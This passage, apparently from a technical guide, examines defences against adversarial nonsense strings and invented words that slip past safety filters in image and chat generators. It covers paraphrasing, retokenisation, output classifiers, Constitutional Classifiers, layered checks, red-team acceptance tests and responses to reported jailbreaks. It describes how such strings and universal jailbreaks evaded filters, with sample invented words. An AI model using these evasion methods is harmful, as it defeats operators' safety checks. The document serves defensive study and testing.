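The most direct way to block invented words is to reject any prompt containing a word that isn't on an approved list. This would block "uccoisegeljaros" even if its meaning were unknown, and it would block most optimised strings because they contain fragments that aren't words. However, it would also reject some ordinary prompts, especially long ones, which are more likely to contain an unlisted word. If 2% of the words in ordinary prompts are missing from the list and the misses are independent, a 30-word prompt has a 45% chance of being rejected. If only 0.1% are missing, the chance is still 3%.

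The list also can't be used to tell "Woldenbüchel", which doesn't exist, from a real village that the compiler left out. This may be acceptable for an image service with a narrow purpose, such as drawing furniture for a shop, because its customers use few unusual words. A general service could instead ask the user what an unknown word means and send the generator only the explanation.

One kind of check on individual tokens looks for under-trained tokens, using the unusual embeddings that Land and Bartolo described. The operator can test the whole vocabulary in advance and store a list, so checking each prompt takes only a lookup. It's usually better to replace such a token with a tested sequence of shorter tokens than to reject the prompt, because most people who send one are asking about a real product or username.

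The other form compares each word with the forbidden concepts, whereas a simpler filter compares only the prompt as a whole. It would catch the nonsense string from the earlier toy example even with a teapot added to the prompt, because it scores the string separately. It has to check whole words because fragments such as "uc" may not resemble anything until the encoder combines them. It also makes many more comparisons. Checking a 20-word prompt against 700 concepts takes 14,000 comparisons, so if one in a million gives a falsely high score, the filter rejects about 1.4% of harmless prompts of that length.

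*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* uses perplexity to flag individual tokens that are improbable under the model, and takes their neighbours into account. The neighbours matter because one improbable token is usually a name or a typing error, while an optimised string has many in a row.

### Paraphrasing

In the paraphrasing defence, another language model restates the input, and the main model receives only the new version. An optimised string depends on exact tokens, so paraphrasing should disrupt it while preserving the meaning of an ordinary request. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase harmful requests with added nonsense. The table shows how often three open models of the time complied.

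| Model | With the string | With the string, after paraphrasing | Plain request without the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

After paraphrasing, the first two models complied about as often as they did without an added string. The defence achieved little on Alpaca because that model usually complied with the plain request anyway, and removing the effect of the nonsense can't make a model refuse what it never learned to refuse. The small drop on Alpaca came from ChatGPT refusing to paraphrase some requests it recognised as harmful.

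Paraphrasing made the answers to ordinary instructions about 10% worse on two of the models and 15% worse on Guanaco. Part of the loss may be due to the test's 100-token limit on paraphrases. ChatGPT also sometimes answered an instruction instead of restating it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. In the Gemini tests, by contrast, the average quality score for harmless prompts was 0.287 without paraphrasing and 0.305 with it. According to the report, its data may not have included long or detailed prompts, for which paraphrasing is most likely to do harm. For example, a paraphrase of an invoice could change a digit of the account number.

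The Gemini report also notes that paraphrasing adds delay. A classifier can run while the main model is already writing, and the service can discard the answer if the classifier flags the prompt. A paraphrase has to be finished before the main model starts, so the user waits for both. Jain and colleagues therefore recommend paraphrasing only flagged prompts. If the screen wrongly flags 6% of ordinary prompts, and paraphrasing makes those answers 10% worse, the average loss across ordinary prompts is only 0.6%. Users whose prompts are wrongly flagged still get a slightly worse answer, whereas a plain filter would give them no answer.

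The paraphrasing model can also be attacked. Jain and colleagues used access to the weights of a Llama 2 paraphraser to find a nonsense prompt that made it return a chosen ten-token string exactly. They expect this to be much harder when the attacker can't inspect the paraphraser, but didn't test that case.

Invented words are harder to handle because the paraphraser, like any language model that rewrites prompts, may copy them unchanged. An operator can measure this by giving it prompts with harmless invented words, such as Millière's, and counting how many it copies. For an image service, telling the paraphraser to use only dictionary words would remove the invented words, but it would also remove any real names in the request.

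### Splitting the text into different tokens

A tokeniser can also split the same text differently by skipping some of its merge rules at random. If the tokeniser in the earlier toy example skips its last rule, it splits "mipplo" into four tokens instead of three. The user's wording doesn't change, but an optimised string may lose a combination of tokens it depends on. Jain and colleagues skipped 40% of the merges and measured how often three models complied with harmful requests.

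| | Vicuna | Guanaco | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the string, normal tokens | 79% | 95% | 70% |
| With the string, other tokens | 52% | 52% | 78% |
| Plain request, normal tokens | 6% | 31% | 78% |
| Plain request, other tokens | 11% | 33% | 73% |

The defence weakened the strings on Vicuna and Guanaco, but more than half of the attacks still worked. The Falcon results are uninformative because the model complied with most plain requests and the string gave the attacker no advantage. The last two rows show that, as a side effect, Vicuna complied with plain harmful requests almost twice as often when their tokens were unusual, perhaps because it had learned to refuse them only in their normal form. Jain and colleagues suggest training models on randomly split text to correct this.

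Answers to normal instructions also got worse. In comparisons, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54% to 48% and Guanaco's from 53% to 49%. Prompts also take up more tokens because the text is split into smaller pieces.

Splitting invented words into different tokens probably won't hide their meaning, because Millière's hybrid words worked in DALL-E 2 no matter where he had cut the real words to make them.

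### Random changes and a vote

Another defence relies on the fragility of optimised strings. The operator makes several copies of the input, changes a few tokens at random in each, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. If most copies lead to a refusal or a confused reply, the service refuses.

Suppose each copy has one changed token in the string and still works 30% of the time, slightly more often than Cherepanova and Zou's strings did. With five copies, the chance that three or more work is 16%. If changing a second token reduces the rate to 10%, the chance falls to 0.9%. These figures assume that the copies succeed or fail independently. If instead 30% of the strings still work after any single change and the rest never do, the vote blocks no more strings than altering one copy would, and 30% still get through.

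The changes also have to hit the string. When 20 optimised tokens sit among 180 ordinary ones, a single random change hits one of them only one time in ten. Changing each token with a probability of 10% solves this fairly well, because the string stays intact in only 12% of copies. But a legitimate request of the same length loses or changes about 20 tokens per copy, and one of them may be the word "not" or part of a price. Five copies also cost about five times as much to run. An image service would also need a rule for what counts as a majority among five different pictures.

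Majority voting is unlikely to stop invented words. Changing one fragment of "uccoisegeljaros" leaves the fragments from other languages intact. If most of the altered copies still produce birds, the picture that the filter was supposed to prevent will pass the vote.

Making the same change to every input takes less computation than a vote. Cherepanova and Zou propose removing punctuation, because almost all of their nonsense strings for Llama 2 depended on it. But an attacker who knows about this defense can search for strings without punctuation. Removing punctuation would also damage legitimate inputs, for example by changing a dose of 3.5 mg to 35 mg.

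## Checking outputs and testing the defences together

An output filter doesn't damage legitimate requests in this way, because it checks what the model has produced and leaves the prompt unchanged. Error rates measured with readable prompts should therefore apply to nonsense prompts too, as long as both kinds of prompt produce similar pictures.

But an output filter can only stop outputs that break a rule, so it doesn't help against hidden steering or mishandled tokens.

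### Checking a finished picture

In 2022, Millière suggested two ways of checking pictures but tested neither. One is a classifier that recognises forbidden images. The other, mentioned earlier, applies a blocklist to the words closest to the picture. If the closest words are "finch", "twig" and "feather", a blocklist that contains "finch" stops the picture, whatever the user typed. The operator can forbid a new subject by adding a word, without training anything. However, it is hard to choose how many words to look up. "Gull" may not be among the ten closest words for a harbour scene with a gull in one corner, but looking up 100 would bring in words for things that aren't in the picture.

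Early output filters were unreliable. Stöckl (2022), in *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, used the model to generate ten pictures for each of 26,204 nouns, with the noun's dictionary definition as the prompt. The built-in filter replaced 4,620 of the 262,040 pictures (1.76%) with black images, including some of harmless subjects such as "System Clock". Stöckl didn't count how many of the blanked pictures were really explicit, so 1.76% is only a rough upper limit on the false positive rate for these prompts. The filter also let some sexual content through, and Stöckl cites an earlier finding that it ignored violence.

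Newer filters are better but still make many mistakes. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic labels with human ones on 400 generated pictures. Stable Diffusion's filter matched the human labels on 59.0% of the pictures. The Moderation API, which the study used as its classifier, matched them on 89.2%, leaving about 43 pictures with wrong labels.

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) had people judge 1,500 pictures from five open generators, then measured how many of the harmful ones each moderation tool flagged. OpenAI's tool flagged 68.6% of the violent pictures, Amazon's Rekognition 63.4% and Google's ShieldGemma 37.2%. OpenAI's tool flagged only 14.9% of the self-harm pictures.

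When OpenAI's tool flagged a picture as violent in the test, it was right 93.4% of the time. As with perplexity screens, most flags would be wrong in ordinary traffic, where forbidden content is rare. If half of the test pictures were violent, the tool must have wrongly flagged about 4.8% of the others. In traffic where only one picture in 1,000 is violent, a million pictures would then produce 686 correct flags and about 48,000 wrong ones.

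Images can also hide content from moderation classifiers. *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) reports that the classifiers' accuracy fell to 20.9% for hate speech and 24.5% for hate symbols when AI-generated optical illusions hid the message.

A weak generator can make a service look safe even if its filter is poor. Leng and colleagues gave seven generators 50 prompts in convoluted language. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled pictures 80% of the time, and the Moderation API labelled almost all such pictures safe. The generator also produced garbled pictures 75.5% of the time for harmless versions of the prompts, so the failures came from its inability to interpret the prompts. The five newer models, which combine a language model with image generation, produced garbled pictures at most 5.5% of the time.

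When Leng and colleagues translated another set of unsafe prompts into Chinese, both Stable Diffusion models produced no unsafe pictures, but one of the newer models produced them 24% of the time. The study didn't cover invented words, but a generator that handles more languages may well interpret more of these words too. An operator who switches to such a generator should expect more unsafe pictures to reach the output filter.

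### Checking text and actions in time

An image service can check a picture before showing it, but chat services usually show text while the model is still writing, so a check may come too late. Suppose a service checks a reply every 50 tokens, each check takes half a second, and the model writes 80 tokens a second. The user may see 90 forbidden tokens before the text stops, 50 written before the check began and 40 during it. Delaying the text by 90 tokens would prevent this, but the user would wait about 1.1 seconds longer for the first word.

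*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster filter from Anthropic that scores the reply after every token and stops it when the score passes a threshold. In a test on 10,000 replies to attacks, the filter and a separate check on prompts together blocked 96.7%. In 117 cases, though, the text a user would have seen before the block was harmful by itself. A test that counted only blocked replies would have recorded these cases as successes.

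The software around a filter can also fail. One tester seemed to have completely defeated an early version of Anthropic's system, but the cause was an implementation error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

Using a classifier to block an agent's reply doesn't help if the agent has already issued a refund or sent an email, because those actions are hard to undo. The operator should check each proposed action before the agent can carry it out. For a refund, an ordinary program can compare the amount and the account number with the company's records, and nonsense in the customer's document doesn't affect the comparison. Slower checks can run afterwards for actions that are easy to reverse, such as saving a draft.

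Checking everything before replying takes time and computation. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that OpenAI sometimes runs its safety reasoning model alongside the reply instead of before it, to keep delays short. It also reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model in public deployment, which takes significant computation.

### Judging the prompt and the reply together

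Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. A language model then wrote examples of both kinds, which the researchers used to train one classifier for prompts and another for replies. The classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's post about the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the increase in refusals, measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, wasn't statistically significant.

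Separate classifiers for prompts and replies can struggle when a reply makes sense only alongside the question. "Yes, about forty of them" may be harmless or harmful, depending on the question. So Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used one classifier for the whole exchange. It scores the prompt alone, then scores the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it, taking the prompt into account. This should work well against nonsense prompts, because a forbidden answer in plain words is easy to judge even if the question is unintelligible.

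Judging every exchange this way took about 50% more computation than the separate classifiers did. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues added a cheap first stage. In the final version, this is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the numbers that the guarded model computes anyway. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a full classifier, and the system combines their scores:

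final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one token with an unusually high score couldn't get a whole conversation flagged. This may also reduce false alarms on harmless odd inputs, since a product code or an under-trained token might produce such a score.

The table compares the designs. A serious weakness means that an attack got detailed answers to more than five of the testers' eight forbidden questions.

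| Design | Extra computation (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

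The saving in computation is clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. If the first and last designs were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the last one would occur about 15% of the time. But testers found only 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts across the three newer designs, which all judge the whole exchange. If these designs were no better than separate classifiers, a result that good would occur only about 4.5% of the time. Judging prompt and reply together therefore probably helps, although the questions and the payments to testers changed between some of the tests.

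Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, from the 2025 figure of 0.38% to 0.05%. But in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the drop is only about a third. The two designs in between refused even less.

Operators can't apply these rates to their own services. The classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and operators with other concerns need their own rules and measurements. Sharma and colleagues say that output classifiers reduce the danger from optimised strings, but the main results don't separate nonsense prompts from other attacks.

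### How much a second check adds

The benefit of a second check depends on how often it fails on the same attacks as the first:

joint miss rate = first check's miss rate × share of those misses that the second check also misses

Suppose each check misses 5% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the joint rate is still 5% and the second check adds nothing. Most pairs are somewhere in between. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the joint rate is

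0.05² + 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 1.7%

or almost seven times the rate for independent errors.

Two text filters built on the same encoder may well fail on the same prompts. If the encoder places an invented word far from "bird", both filters start from the same misleading numbers. An image check is more likely to fail for reasons unrelated to the prompt's spelling, such as a bird being tiny or half hidden.

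OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT Images 2.0 allow a rough check. Of the forbidden pictures that the prompt filter would have allowed, the image filter missed 17% in standard mode and 24% in thinking mode. The image filter was worth having, but an operator who assumed a 5% miss rate would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of three to five.

As Sharma and colleagues added layers one at a time, the attack success rate fell from 14% with the model's own training alone to 2% with a prompt classifier and 0.5% with a reply classifier as well. The last layer therefore missed a quarter of the attacks that reached it. These figures appear to be for a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no real service could accept. An improved version had an even lower attack success rate and about 1.7% false positives, but the testers hadn't designed their attacks against that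 version.

There is also direct evidence that different kinds of checks work better together. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and took less computation. They chose the weights for each pair using the same attacks as in the comparison, which may make all the combinations look slightly better than they are.

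Extra layers can increase false positives. If either of two independent checks can block a request, and each wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, together they block almost 1% of them. In a cascade like Anthropic's, the second stage examines only what the first has flagged. This reduces false positives, but two stages that each miss 5% of harmful requests could together miss almost 10%. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold for flagging, so that it misses very little.

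A persistent attacker can get through even when the defences have a low joint miss rate. At a rate of 0.25%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 92% chance of getting through at least once.

### An acceptance test

Before release, the operator should test the complete system, including the software that stops replies and carries out actions. The operator must set limits for misses and false positives beforehand. Both limits are necessary because a filter could eliminate misses by rejecting everything, or false positives by rejecting nothing.

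The people who tune the defence must not see the nonsense strings used to test it. Holding back individual strings isn't enough, because a word made from the same fragments as one in the tuning set is hardly new. Sharma and colleagues held back whole methods of altering a prompt and built 5,681 test attacks from them. For nonsense prompts, an operator could hold back all invented words that draw on one language and all optimised strings found by one search method. The test can use a harmless subject in place of the forbidden one, as the audit did with birds.

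The tests should include only strings that work with the defences switched off. Otherwise, prompts that the generator cannot interpret will count as successes for the filter.

The harmless inputs should include product codes, misspelt questions, program errors, damaged scans and every language the service supports. The operator should report the results for each group separately. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, for instance, refusals rose more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions than in general traffic.

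These pass marks are for an invented service:

| Part of the test | Limit | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out nonsense strings | 2% missed | 500 | At most 4 get through |
| Harmless odd inputs | 1% rejected | 2,000 | At most 12 rejected |
| Ordinary traffic | 0.1% rejected | 20,000 | At most 12 rejected |
| Testers who know the defence | No method that works repeatedly | Two weeks | None found |

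The pass marks are stricter than the limits so that a defence that exceeds a limit is unlikely to pass by chance. A defence that misses 2% of strings would let through ten of 500 on average, and would let through four or fewer only about 3% of the time. A filter at either false positive limit would reject 20 inputs on average, and would reject 12 or fewer only about 4% of the time.

Testers need to know how the defence works, because a serious attacker will try to find out. As Cunningham and colleagues note, attackers typically find new ways around defences that used to work, so a defence's score against a fixed set of attacks may greatly overstate its strength. Sharma and colleagues described the system's design to their testers and told them which of their submitted answers had succeeded. The 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours on the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak,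 an attack that gets detailed answers to all the forbidden questions.

In a public demo that followed, 339 people attacked a system with these classifiers for a week. Anthropic reports that the system withstood the attacks for five days, but in the last two days four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A five-day test would have missed these failures. The results also depend on the testers' skill. Nobody in Anthropic's paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the 2026 design, which uses two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

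The operator also has to check how the test is scored. In the public demo, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one question. In the earlier programme, some of the best results came from very long answers that scored points but were of little use to an attacker. A person should therefore review a sample of the grades, including any the grader left blank.

### Responding to a newly reported string

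Suppose a user of a service that forbids pictures of birds reports that "voiscellpajaraux" gets past its filters. The operator first tries to reproduce the effect with the same controlled test used for any other nonsense prompt. The log should show the result of each check. If the image filter missed a clear picture of a bird, the operator should fix that filter before the others, because the fix also protects against every other word for birds.

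The operator can contain the problem within hours by blocking the exact string and obvious variants with different capitals or spacing. If the string makes an agent take an action, it may be safer to suspend that action or require a person's approval for it. The operator should also search past traffic to see whether anyone else has used the string. The operator should share the string only with the people working on the repair, since anyone can use it once it is public, as happened with Claude's refusal string.

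Blocking one nonsense word doesn't block others built from the same fragments. To test a repair, the operator could build 40 new words from those fragments, give 20 to the people making the repair and keep the other 20 secret. If 15 of the secret words produced birds before the repair and only one does afterwards, the repair works against most words of this kind. If 14 still do, it has probably blocked only the examples. The operator also needs to rerun the harmless odd inputs, because a stricter filter may reject the names of real places. Retraining the generator is slower and may also leave related strings working, so the operator usually has to repair the filters first.

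Operators can also look for strings that nobody has reported. Anthropic suggests monitoring traffic for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigating those users, and updating the classifiers if the users have found a weakness. This would help against someone who makes 1,000 attempts, since most failed attempts leave a record. For its demo, Anthropic provided a form for reporting successful attacks and asked participants to follow its disclosure policy. A constitution makes the classifiers easier to update because developers can add a rule and have a language model write new training examples for it.

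The operator should add every reported string, along with similar strings, to a permanent set of tests and run the set after any change to the model, the tokeniser, a filter or a threshold. Sharma and colleagues recommend such tests because a new version can be better overall and still be more vulnerable to one type of attack. A probe has to be retrained for each new model because it reads the internal numbers of one specific model. The operator should switch off temporary blocks during these tests, or the old string will seem fixed even if the weakness remains.
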